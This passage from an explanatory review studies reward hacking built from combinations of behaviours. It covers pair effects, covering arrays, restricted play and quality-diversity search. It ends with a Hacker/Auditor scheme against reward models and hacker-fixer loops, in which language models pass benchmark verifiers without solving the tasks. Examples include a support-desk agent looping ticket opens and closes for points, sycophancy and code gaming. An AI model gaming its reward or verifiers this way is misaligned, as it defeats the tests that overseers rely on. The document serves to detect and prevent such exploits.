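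Testing each behaviour alone would give scores of 3 and 2 whether the pair effect was −25, 0 or +25. A proxy reward that adds the two scores gives the agent 5 for doing both. If the agent switches from only sending reset links to doing both, the proxy rises from 2 to 5 while the true value falls from 2 to −20, so the proxy is hackable even though both of its scores are correct.

Thirty behaviours have 30 single effects and 435 pair effects, so testing each behaviour alone measures only 30 of the 465 unknowns. Testing all thirty together adds the sum of all the pair effects, in which many small benefits may cancel out a large harm. Testers can also switch off one behaviour at a time and measure the change, which gives the sum of the pair effects involving that behaviour. Together, these tests provide only 30 independent facts about the 435 pair effects.

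Two reward models trained only on examples of single behaviours may both fit every example perfectly and still give opposite scores to a pair of behaviours. Because the training data contain no pairs, these scores come from assumptions built into the models. A weighted sum, for example, assumes that combining two behaviours has no effect beyond their separate contributions.

The argument also applies to larger combinations. If three behaviours have an effect that none of their pairs has, tests of every single behaviour and every pair will miss it. The formula leaves out order and repetition, so it cannot describe the open-and-close loop.

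### How many pair effects to expect

The derivation does not show how many of the 435 pair effects are large enough to matter. If only a few are, testers have a much easier job than the count suggests.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the number grows quickly as agents gain tools. They assume that an agent with T tools has at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

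separate aspects of quality, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact in a meaningful way. With α = 0.1, 30 tools give about 74 aspects and 100 tools give 595. If the budget for evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of aspects that developers can check falls towards zero.

The conclusion depends on α staying above some fixed level as T grows. Wang and Huang assume this as an axiom and do not measure it. If each tool interacted with only four others, regardless of the total number of tools, there would be 2T interacting pairs, and a budget that grew in proportion to T could keep up. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by comparison with software modules, but Apel and colleagues expected software features to have far fewer actual interactions than possible ones.

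One judge could score the whole attempt, including any interactions, and that single score would be enough if it ranked attempts as the true reward does. This weakens Wang and Huang's objection that a single number carries too little information about many aspects of quality. But it is hard to get a judge to rank attempts correctly when they contain combinations it has never seen.

### Proxies that leave features out

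*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result under narrower assumptions. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot's proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but a shared constraint limits how much of them the world can hold at once. The robot keeps raising its proxy score until the score approaches the maximum possible.

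If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce one a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. That minimum might be tolerable, so disaster requires two more conditions. Large changes in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. True value then ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

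Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. As an illustration, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with 3 for each attribute in the proxy and 6 for each of the others.

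| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, which could easily persuade the designers that the proxy is working. The true value then falls below where it started. The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. This shows that the theorem's disastrous outcome depends heavily on how far an omitted attribute can fall.

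More advertising revenue does harm only through what it displaces, so a designer who checks each attribute separately would not see the harm. The theorem does not carry over directly to the 435 pair effects, even if they are treated as omitted attributes. It assumes that the robot can trade attributes against one another, whereas a pair effect follows automatically from which behaviours the agent shows.

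Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome changes if the robot leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, or if a person updates the proxy before the robot has changed much in the world. They acknowledge that making a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. Updating the proxy guarantees improvement only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

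### Whether training would reach the bad policy

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. They also report that in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The pair-effect derivation does not show whether an agent will learn to hack either, because it concerns only what tests can reveal.

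Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can predict where the robot ends up only because they assume it optimises the proxy almost completely. Real training may stop much earlier, as in the balanced row of the table, and how far it gets depends partly on how capable the agent is.

A small error in the reward is not a reliable sign of safety. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example with a final goal and a stepping stone towards it. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get more. If the proxy also gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there and never reaches the goal. An agent that optimises the proxy poorly might still reach the goal by accident.

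## The case for testing combinations systematically

Testing behaviours one at a time doesn't show how pairs interact, and thirty behaviours form over a billion sets. Testers therefore need a reason to expect most of the problems in a small share of those sets. Researchers in combinatorial testing, a branch of software engineering, argue that most recorded software failures require only a few factors to occur together. They add that one test can contain hundreds of small combinations, so a short list of tests can include every one. These researchers include Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Yu Lei, Charles Colbourn and Erin Lanus.

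Most failures come from one factor or from two acting together, and progressively fewer come from three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the interaction rule in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010).

### What the failure records show

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, read 329 error reports from a large NASA system, still in development, that collects, stores and analyses scientific data. For each failure they counted the conditions, or factors, that had to hold at once. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide adds network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. Each figure below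 is the percentage of a system's failures that need no more factors than the number in the column heading.

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
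| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance module, while the others arose naturally. Testing every pair of factors would have exposed between 53% and 97% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six factors. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) adds data from the database program MySQL and also reports no failure that needed more than six. On its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

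The records have gaps, and only 109 of 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information for a count. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), who counted the browser and server bugs in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software*, warn that the reports do not describe how thoroughly anyone had tested the software. Users and developers may have found the easy bugs first, which would make failures look simpler than they are. Another error makes failures look more complex, because some server reports listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered.

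Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that failures in finished products took fewer factors to trigger than failures in development. They had expected the opposite, since testing should already have removed the simple failures. The later network-security figures, which also come from finished products, fit that expectation better, because a single factor triggered only 17% of the failures.

The numbers may be low because programmers write simple conditions. The 2010 guide reports that, of 7,685 branching and looping conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on at most three. A hand-written reward function is a program of this kind, so the interaction rule may well apply to it. The rule less obviously applies to a reward model or a language-model judge, which has no list of short conditions and may respond to many features of an answer at once. The six recorded exploits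 described earlier had three or four main ingredients each, which fits the rule, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to confirm it.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor. It has strength t if, for any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. For three on/off factors, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 make an array of strength two. Each digit gives the setting of one factor, with 1 for on. The table below shows how each test sets each pair of factors:

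| Test | Factors 1 and 2 | Factors 1 and 3 | Factors 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The array tests every pair of factors in all four on/off settings. Three pairs with four settings each make 12 combinations, and each test covers three of them, so at least four tests are needed. The array leaves out 111, so it would miss a fault that needs all three factors on. It also never switches on one factor alone, so testers who want single-behaviour results must run those tests separately.

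The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, show that six tests cover all pairs of ten on/off factors, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. One such array follows from a construction they describe:

| Test | Settings of factors 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
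| 3 | 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 |

Every factor is on in test 1. Each factor is then on in exactly two of the remaining five tests, and no two factors have the same two tests. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so the six tests can cover up to ten factors. Any two factors appear in all four on/off combinations. Both are on in test 1. Since their later tests differ, each is on at least once while the other is off. Together they use at most four of the five later tests, so both are off in at least one.

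In general, N tests are enough for up to

(N − 1 choose ⌈N/2⌉)

on/off factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests handle 15 factors and eight handle 35. All 435 pairs among thirty behaviours, in all four settings of each pair, therefore fit into eight tests. At one minute per test, that is eight minutes instead of the seven hours it would take to run the pairs one at a time.

Higher strengths require more tests. The array that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei print covers all triples of ten on/off factors in 13 tests. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests at strength t grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Extra factors therefore add relatively few tests, while each increase in strength multiplies the number by roughly v. Twenty factors with ten values each have 10²⁰ settings. One existing tool covers all their pairs in 180 tests, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering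 all sets of four might take 20,000.

Random testing also covers many combinations, but it takes many more tests to reach the last few. According to the 2010 guide, covering every three-way combination of values for ten factors with four values each takes 151 tests with a covering array and more than 900 with purely random generation.

### Building an array one factor at a time

The construction above works only for pairs of on/off factors. For other cases, testers use a program. One widely used method, IPOG, extends a strategy called in-parameter-order to any strength t. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) outlines the strategy. The program starts with tests covering every combination of values for the first t factors, then adds the other factors one at a time. For each new factor, it first fills in values in the existing tests, then adds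 tests for any combinations still missing.

For four on/off factors and strength two, the steps run as follows:

1. List every combination of the first two factors: 00, 01, 10, 11.
2. Add the third factor. For each test in turn, choose the value that covers the most new pairs. This gives 000, 011, 101 and 110. Every pair is present, so the program adds no tests.
3. Add the fourth factor in the same way. This gives 0000, 0111, 1011 and 1100, after the program breaks a tie in the third test.
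4. Look for missing pairs. The third and fourth factors are always equal, so no test has one on and the other off.
5. Add two tests, one ending in 01 and one ending in 10. The first two factors can take any values in these tests.

The result has six tests, although five would have been enough (0001, 0111, 1011, 1100 and 0010). The program chose the best value for each test as it went and never revised earlier choices. That makes it fast enough for large problems but does not guarantee the smallest array. An extra test adds little work when a computer runs it, but more if an expert then has to read a long transcript.

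### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations are impossible. A word processor cannot make the same text both subscript and superscript, and a support agent cannot close a follow-up that nobody has opened. If a test includes an impossible combination, nobody can run it, and the other combinations in that test go untested. Testers therefore give the generator a list of constraints so that it covers only the valid combinations.

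*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 possible combinations. One rule removes two of them by excluding the ordinary local network with Linux and Internet Explorer. Nine of the remaining 34 are enough to cover every valid pair of options.

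Constraints can also imply further constraints. If an agent can reopen only a ticket it has closed, and can close only a ticket it has opened, then it cannot reopen a ticket it never opened. The generator has to derive these implied constraints, or it will search for tests that cannot exist. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest array for pairs is easy without constraints but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Most tools search for a good array instead of the smallest one.

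Constraints are particularly risky in reward testing because they can exclude the exploits that the tests are meant to find. A designer might declare that an agent never closes a ticket without working on it, because no member of staff would. The generator would then leave the support-desk loop out of the tests. A constraint is safe only if the environment enforces it.

### Identifying the guilty combination

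A covering array can show that something is wrong without showing which combination caused it. In the four-test array above, suppose only test 011 fails. Three pairs occur only in that test, and any of them could equally have caused the failure: factor 1 off with factor 2 on, factor 1 off with factor 3 on, and factors 2 and 3 both on.

When a test fails, testers can find the combination that caused it by running more tests, choosing each one based on the last result. A locating array makes these extra tests unnecessary. Colbourn and McClary, who introduced the idea, required each possible faulty combination to appear in a different set of tests, so that the pattern of failures identifies the cause. Dougherty and colleagues give an example with seven tests for four on/off factors. In their array, "factor 1 off and factor 3 off" appears in tests 4 and 5, while "factor 2 on and factor 4 off"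 appears in tests 1 and 2. If only tests 4 and 5 fail, the cause is "factor 1 off and factor 3 off".

A locating array can identify the faulty combinations only if the tester has assumed the right number of them. Most locating arrays allow for one, because allowing for two is far harder. With 20 factors of three values each, there are 1,710 combinations of two values. These can be paired in 1,461,195 ways, and a program that compared every pair with every other would need over a trillion comparisons.

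Chance also makes a single failed test weak evidence. An agent may act differently in two attempts at the same task, and a language-model judge may give the same answer two different scores. Dougherty and colleagues therefore require the sets of tests for any two suspects to differ in several places. This makes the array longer, but it prevents one misleading result from causing one suspect to be mistaken for another.

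### When the order of steps matters

Covering arrays record which behaviours are present, but not their order. In the support-desk example, both the intended work and the loop involve opening follow-ups and closing tickets. A test that switches on both behaviours can therefore end with 9 points and three helped customers, and the tester would see nothing wrong. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo acknowledged that the approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events.

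Sequence covering arrays are meant to fill this gap. Each test is an ordering of events, and for any t events, every possible order appears in at least one test, perhaps with other events in between. Two tests are enough to cover pairs, however many events there are, because any ordering and its reverse together contain every pair in both orders. Three events have six possible orders, so covering every order of three events takes at least six tests. The generator that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe also lets testers prohibit sequences, such as closing a follow-up before opening it.

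An ordered test for the support desk would have the agent open a follow-up and then close it. This sequence earns 3 points for 2 actions and helps nobody. The intended mix earns 9 points for 18 actions, or 1 point for every 2 actions, so the sequence earns three times as many points per action.

The tester has to record the reward after each step to see this clearly, since other events may come between the opening and the closing. A sequence array also does not cover repetition if each event happens only once per test. The tester would have to notice that the desk is back where it started, with no follow-ups open, and conclude that the agent could repeat the sequence nine more times. A simple extra check would flag any sequence that earns points and returns the environment to an earlier state. CoastRunners might have failed such a check, because its targets reappeared after the boat hit them.

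### Coverage in machine learning

Lanus and others have adapted these ideas to systems that learn from data. There the main concern is whether a model will meet combinations in use that were absent from its training. They measure this with set-difference coverage. If Tₜ is the set of t-way combinations of values in the new data and Sₜ is the same for the training data, the measure is

(number of combinations in Tₜ but not in Sₜ) / (number of combinations in Tₜ).

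It is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the new data, and 1 if they contain none.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of several rotations. They described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls on a map of 25 regions. A second network, which compresses images, produced the map. Four factors give each image six pairs of values, and an image was "uncovered" if the training images lacked any of those pairs.

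| Rotation | Uncovered images out of 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

At every rotation, the network did worse on images that contained an unfamiliar pair. The pairs themselves seem to matter, because when Cody and colleagues counted every image in an affected region of the map as uncovered, the gap narrowed, and at the two largest rotations it reversed.

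The same table shows the limits of coverage. At 45° the network misread about half of the covered images, because images with familiar pairs of the four listed factors were still unfamiliar in other ways. The results also depended heavily on which factors were listed. In early experiments, leaving out the map region removed the correlation between coverage and error, since the closed loop and the darkness barely change when an image rotates.

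In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used coverage to decide which examples people should label next. They prioritised examples containing combinations of up to six features when those combinations were missing from the labelled data. Across six datasets, their best method, which combined coverage with the model's uncertainty, came first in six comparisons. This was close behind query by committee, an established method that picks the examples several models find most uncertain on average, which came first in seven.

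The evidence that coverage predicts success is broader for ordinary software. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on open-source projects and concluded that the share of value combinations a set contains predicts how many faults it detects. They also report that others have begun to use combinatorial testing to assess language models.

None of these experiments tests a reward function before an agent trains on it. The case for using the method on reward functions rests on an analogy with software and on the results for classifiers.

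### Applying the method to a reward

Applied to a reward, the method would have five steps:

1. List the factors. These can be behaviours, terms of the reward or features of the environment, each with a few values. For the support desk, they might include the type of ticket, whether anyone has worked on it, and how many follow-ups are open.
2. Generate an array of the chosen strength, with constraints only for combinations that the environment makes impossible.
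3. Produce each combination by force. Testers can script the agent's actions, set the state of the environment directly, or instruct a language model to write an answer that meets some rubric criteria and fails others.
4. Score each result twice, with the reward and with a trusted assessment of what the designers want.
5. Look for disagreements, then run further tests to find the combination responsible.

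Testers can check a combination even if the agent that will later train on the reward can't produce it. In Motif, a tester could have reached the flawed oracle check by setting the game's state directly, without a skilled agent.

A small array also makes slow, careful assessment practical. Training may require scores for too many attempts for people to review each one carefully, but experts have time to read every transcript from eight tests, or even a few hundred. Designers may therefore have a trustworthy assessment that is too slow to use as the training reward but can still be used to test combinations.

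Software testers call the need to know the correct result the oracle problem. The simplest approach is to look for crashes, but this would miss the support-desk loop, which runs without crashing. Testers can also write assertions, which are statements that must always hold. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that assertions combined with combinatorial tests found 80% to 90% of errors in smart-card software. For the support desk, an assertion might require that somebody worked on a ticket before it closed. Such rules describe only part of what the designers want, but each can expose many related exploits.

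The disagreements in step 5 need some care, because one test contains many behaviours and good ones can hide a bad pair. Take the earlier pair of an email change and a password reset, worth 3 and 2 separately, with a pair effect of −25. Suppose the same test includes 13 other behaviours worth 2 each:

- reward = 3 + 2 + 26 = 31
- true value = 3 + 2 − 25 + 26 = 6

An assessor who asks only whether the session did more good than harm would pass it. One who scores it on the same scale as the reward would see a gap of 25. If the assessor can only rank sessions, the tester can compare every test with every other and look for pairs that the reward puts in the wrong order. Eight tests allow 28 comparisons, and a single reversal shows that the reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Finding no reversal shows much less, because eight tests cannot measure 435 separate pair effects.

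Coverage can also be useful after testing. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes treating the share of untested combinations as a measure of the remaining risk. In AI training, developers could apply the set-difference measure to rollouts to find combinations that appear in training but not in the tests. A sudden rise in this measure would suggest that the agent had started using combinations for which nobody had checked the reward.

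### Who writes the list of factors

The designers who overlooked a combination usually also write the list of factors, so they may leave out the factor that matters. Kuhn and Reilly recognised a version of this problem in 2002, when they wrote that combinatorial testing needs faults that involve few conditions and testers who can list those conditions in advance from the specifications. Their data supported the first requirement, but they called the second "more problematic" because almost every condition in the browser reports appeared in only one report. A list built from past bugs would have missed most of the conditions behind later ones.

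Supporters can answer that listing individual behaviours is much easier than foreseeing what they do together. The designers of the support desk had set the points for opening follow-ups and for closing tickets, so they knew agents could do both. They only failed to combine the two, and a generator produces such combinations automatically.

Testers can also take some lists from the environment's code. In NetHack, hallucination is one of a limited number of conditions that can affect a character. A tester who paired every condition with every task would have tried hallucination with the oracle task, even with no reason to suspect a problem. A single quick test might still have missed the flaw, because the tester would have had to place a monster next to the character and wait until its changing appearance matched the oracle's.

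This answer does not cover cases like the evolved circuit, where the missing factor lay outside the system. Testers can also list the right factor but choose the wrong values for it. They usually divide a wide range of numbers into a few groups and try one number from each, assuming the rest of the group behaves the same way. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo mention the warship USS Yorktown, which was disabled when a zero in one database field led to a division by zero and crashed the local network. Testers who had grouped zero with other small numbers and tried only a 3 would have missed the fault, even though they had tested that field.

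### Faults that an optimiser looks for

The failure records mostly come from people who ran into bugs while using or developing software. A fault that needs five unusual conditions may rarely affect them. But during training, a combination that earns a high reward becomes more frequent once the agent has found it. Suppose a reward has 100 exploitable combinations, distributed like the browser failures. Testing all triples would find 95 of them, but the agent could still exploit the reward by finding any one of the other five.

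Security flaws are a closer comparison, since attackers also look for faults on purpose. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report on 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. A single factor could trigger 93% of them, one or two factors could trigger 99%, and none needed more than three. This suggests that deliberate search does not necessarily turn up complicated combinations. But the records include only vulnerabilities that somebody found, and attackers have no reason to look for complicated ones while simple ones remain. The 2010 guide itself suggests that the failures left after testing and use may involve more variables.

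The testers' best reply is to raise the array's strength to six, so that it covers every combination of settings for any six behaviours. Thirty on/off behaviours form 593,775 sets of six, and each set has 64 possible settings. An array that covers them all needs at least 64 tests and, judging by the growth formula, probably a few hundred. Experts could review that many results before a large training run. If every result were sound and the experts had missed nothing, any remaining exploit would have to involve at least seven listed behaviours, depend on order or repetition, or use something not on the list.

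## The case for searching for exploits with an optimiser

A covering array tests only the factors its designers listed, up to the strength they chose. Supporters of a second approach point out that a combination exploit is a high-scoring policy, and that optimisers are designed to find such policies. They would run an optimiser before the real training, fix any exploits it found and search again.

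Searching with an optimiser doesn't require a full list of ingredients. On the support desk, an optimiser that tries enough sequences of actions will find the 30-point loop even if nobody suspects that opening and closing tickets might interact. It can also find exploits that depend on order or repetition, or that need seven or more behaviours at once. But it lacks the covering array's guarantee, because a search can end without trying the combination that matters.

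The methods come from game design, where designers search for strategies that would spoil a game, and from language model training, where researchers search for ways to earn a reward without doing the task.

### Dominant strategies

Game theorists compare strategies by their payoffs against everything the other players might do. The payoff of strategy s when the others play o is u(s, o).

- Strategy s strictly dominates strategy t if u(s, o) > u(t, o) for every o.
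- It weakly dominates t if u(s, o) ≥ u(t, o) for every o and u(s, o) > u(t, o) for at least one.

If one strategy in a game dominates all the others, players have little reason to play any other way. *Level 12.0*, a game-design course page, advises designers to check for such a dominant strategy even when both players start with identical resources.

An agent training alone has no opponents, so each policy has an average reward. The policy with the highest average beats all the others, and it may be the one the designers wanted. The term "unintended dominant strategy" is therefore used more loosely here, to mean an unintended policy that earns more reward than the ones the designers had in mind.

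The stricter definitions are still useful if session conditions take the place of the opponents. The support-desk loop earns 30 points whichever customers call, while the intended mix earns at most 9, so the loop strictly dominates it. A subtler agent could do the intended work first and then use any spare actions to close a follow-up and open another. This adds 3 points to the usual 9 in a 20-action session, but an 18-action session leaves no time for it, so both policies earn 9. The subtler policy therefore weakly dominates the intended one, and a tester who ran only short sessions would see no difference.

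### Restricted play

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed measuring the importance of a behaviour by forbidding it. Their method has three steps:

1. Forbid one agent to do something, such as playing a particular card.
2. Have it play as well as it can under that restriction against a standard agent.
3. Record how often it wins.

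A tool based on this idea was tested on an educational card game. In an example from *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* (Jaffe, 2013), players who never played a card called Red 1/1 won 11.54% of the time. Their opponent exploited the restriction, so some of the losses may have come from being predictable rather than from lacking the card.

For an agent that trains alone, the tester can replace the win rate with the highest reward that an optimiser reaches. Let M be that reward for a given set of permitted behaviours. The joint effect of behaviours A and B is

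M(A and B) − M(A only) − M(B only) + M(neither).

For opening follow-ups and closing tickets, the joint effect is 30 − 3 − 8 + 0 = 19, which would be hard to miss. If the intended mix had been the best policy, the joint effect would have been 9 − 3 − 8 + 0 = −2, because the two jobs compete for the same 20 actions.

The tester permits the behaviours without prescribing how the agent uses them, so the optimiser can find what order to use them in and how often to repeat them. The drawback is that measuring every pair among thirty behaviours takes 466 training runs: one with none of them permitted, 30 with one and 435 with two.

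A tester can use fewer runs by training one unrestricted agent and then one agent with each behaviour forbidden, for 31 runs in total. If the score collapses when opening is forbidden and also when closing is forbidden, the exploit needs both. This can fail when a reward has two exploits that score about equally well. An agent that loses part of one exploit switches to the other, and its score barely changes. The tester would then have to fix the exploit the agent was using and repeat the process.

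### Curiosity-driven playtesting

An optimiser that pursues only the score may settle on the first good strategy it finds. Curiosity-driven agents explore more widely because they earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One common bonus is

1 / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits so far to situation s. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Testers then search the recorded play for crashes, places that players should not be able to reach, and unexpectedly high scores.

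On the support desk, the situation might be the number of open follow-ups, from 0 to 3. If the bonus counts each action in each situation separately, the agent has a reason to try closing follow-ups as well as opening them. It could open three and close all three in 6 actions, for 3 + 6 = 9 points, which the intended mix takes 18 actions to earn. The tester would see in the log that the desk was then back in its starting state, and could conclude that opening and closing follow-ups earn points in combination and that the agent could repeat the sequence.

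The agent doesn't look for reward, so the testers must record it. They must also describe situations at the right level of detail, or the agent may get stuck as Whidden's Pokémon agent did.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps the best policy of each type instead of a single overall winner. A widely used version, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose a few measurements of behaviour and divide their possible values into cells.
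2. Run some random policies and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick a stored policy, change it slightly and run the result.
4. Store the new policy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the policy already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cells stop improving.

Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used this method in 2015 on a simulated six-legged robot. They sorted its ways of walking by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Five levels for each of six feet make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them. In one of the filled cells, no foot ever touched the ground, because the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

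The support desk shows how the method can reveal a faulty reward. Suppose the tester sorts policies by the number of genuine tickets they resolve and keeps the highest-scoring policy in each cell. A complete search would give these results:

| Genuine tickets resolved | Follow-ups opened | Follow-ups closed | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
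| 1 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The best possible score falls by 5 or 6 points for each additional customer helped. An ordinary search would return only the bottom row. The other rows show that policies that still do much of the job already have the problem.

A tester could look for harmful pairs by keeping a grid for each pair of behaviours, with cells for neither, the first only, the second only, and both. Thirty behaviours form 435 pairs, which need 1,740 cells, and every policy the search tries belongs in one cell of each grid. For opening and closing, the best scores in the four cells would be 0, 3, 8 and 30, the same as in restricted play, but from a single search. The search has to run a great many policies, which is practical in a small simulation but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

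### A hacker and an auditor

For language models, one approach is to train an attacker against the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two systems against a reward model that stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that learns to maximise

R + λ log A − β × (distance from the original model).

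R is the reward model's score for an answer. A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The logarithm is 0 when A is 1 and falls steeply as A approaches 0, so the Hacker must find answers that score well and that the Auditor still rates as likely to be good. The last term keeps the Hacker's text plausible.

The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. It needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers select examples by the score S = (1 − C) × G. G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores an answer that people preferred. C measures how closely the direction from a rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, in the activations, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. S is high when the Hacker's answer scores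 much higher than the preferred answer and seems to do so for the wrong reasons.

In a second stage, the researchers train a new model on the reward R × A^γ, with the Auditor fixed. On a test set where genuine answers and exploits both had high rewards, the Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer that scores 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one that scores 0.21 keeps about 4%.

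The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user even when this makes the response less accurate, and code gaming means passing tests without solving the general problem.

| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
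| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model is the closest test of finding and repairing exploits in advance. It achieved 64% to 85% of the Auditor's improvement over ordinary training, depending on the measure. The rest came from keeping the Auditor in place during training, which an advance search does not include.

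Beigi and colleagues also found that training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. A search for one flaw may therefore uncover others. All the models they tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems.

### Hacker-fixer loops

When a program, called a verifier, checks the work, an attacker can look for flaws in it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common such flaws are. They asked three leading language models to pass the verifiers for 1,968 command-line tasks without solving the tasks. The models could not see the verifiers' code. A language-model judge identified 3,632 successful hacks across 323 of the tasks (16%).

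Related papers give different totals. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which describes the published dataset, reports 331 hackable tasks among 1,860. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 3,632 hacks but 409 hackable tasks, or 22% of the 1,860. This paper and the hacker-fixer paper both count 238 hackable tasks from a collection called SETA. They differ only on the Terminal-Bench family, where this paper counts 171 and the hacker-fixer paper counts 85. These benchmarks share tasks, so the researchers may have removed duplicates differently, but neither paper explains the gap.

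To repair the verifiers, Zhong and colleagues run three language-model agents in a loop:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the verifier to reject the exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the change stays, and if it fails, the loop undoes the change.
4. The hacker attacks the new version. The loop ends when the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

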